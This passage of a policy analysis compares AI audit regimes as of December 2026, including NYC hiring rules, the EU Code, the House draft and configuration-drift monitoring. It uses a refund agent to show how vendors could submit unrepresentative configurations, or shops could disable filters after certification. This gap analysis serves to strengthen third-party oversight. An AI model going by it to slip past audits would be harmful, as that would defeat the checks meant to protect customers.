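Most of these measures concern the tester's relationship with the company, and few would stop a vendor from submitting an unrepresentative copy.

| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Who selects the tester | What it requires about the configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring-tool rules | In force | Employer or vendor | An employer that has used the tool must contribute its own data, if it relies on an audit using other employers' data |
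| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developer | Evaluations should match the model's expected use, including its tools |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Developer | Nothing specific |
| UK roadmap | Government plan | Client | Nothing specific, but plans guidance on access to information |
| House draft | Proposed | Developer, from licensed organisations | Disclosure of limits; possible new audit after a substantial modification |
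| Assurance levels | Proposed | Company, on standard terms | A check against the system in use, from the second level up |
| Federation's clearinghouse | Proposed | Clearinghouse | Nothing in its four main recommendations |

The accord's wording leaves a particularly large gap, because an auditor could confirm that the refund agent's filter operates as intended without asking how many shops have turned it off. If the vendor intended shops to have that choice, the control would still be working as designed.

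The House draft does more to address changes made after an audit. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Adding a feature or releasing the model's weights could qualify. The regulator could then order another audit, and the seven-day reporting rule also covers material changes to a model. A report within seven days would come much sooner than AIUC-1's next quarterly test, which could be up to three months away. But the draft addresses risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The refund agent would have to pay more than ten million wrong refunds of $100 each to cause that much loss.

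Brundage and colleagues propose continuous automated monitoring for "configuration drift", to catch changes that could invalidate an audit's findings. For the refund agent, software could alert the certifier whenever the model version or filter rules changed. Such monitoring would be less useful for settings that each shop controls, unless the vendor also regularly reported how many shops used each setting.

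Those settings are hard to predict before a product goes on sale. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse an AI system in different contexts. The EU Code partly addresses this by telling evaluators to consider how companies already use similar models, as well as the developer's plans. The refund agent's tester could likewise start from the settings that shops chose for the previous version.

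New York's rule on data links the test most closely to the customer. An employer that has already used a hiring tool may rely on an audit based on other employers' data only if it also gave the auditor data from its own use. The auditor calculates whether the tool favours some groups over others but does not attack it, so a red-teaming scheme could not copy the rule directly. But the scheme could let a shop rely on the certificate only if the tester had attacked the agent with that shop's combination of filter, refund ceiling and approval rules. The vendor would then have a commercial reason to submit the configurations its customers use.
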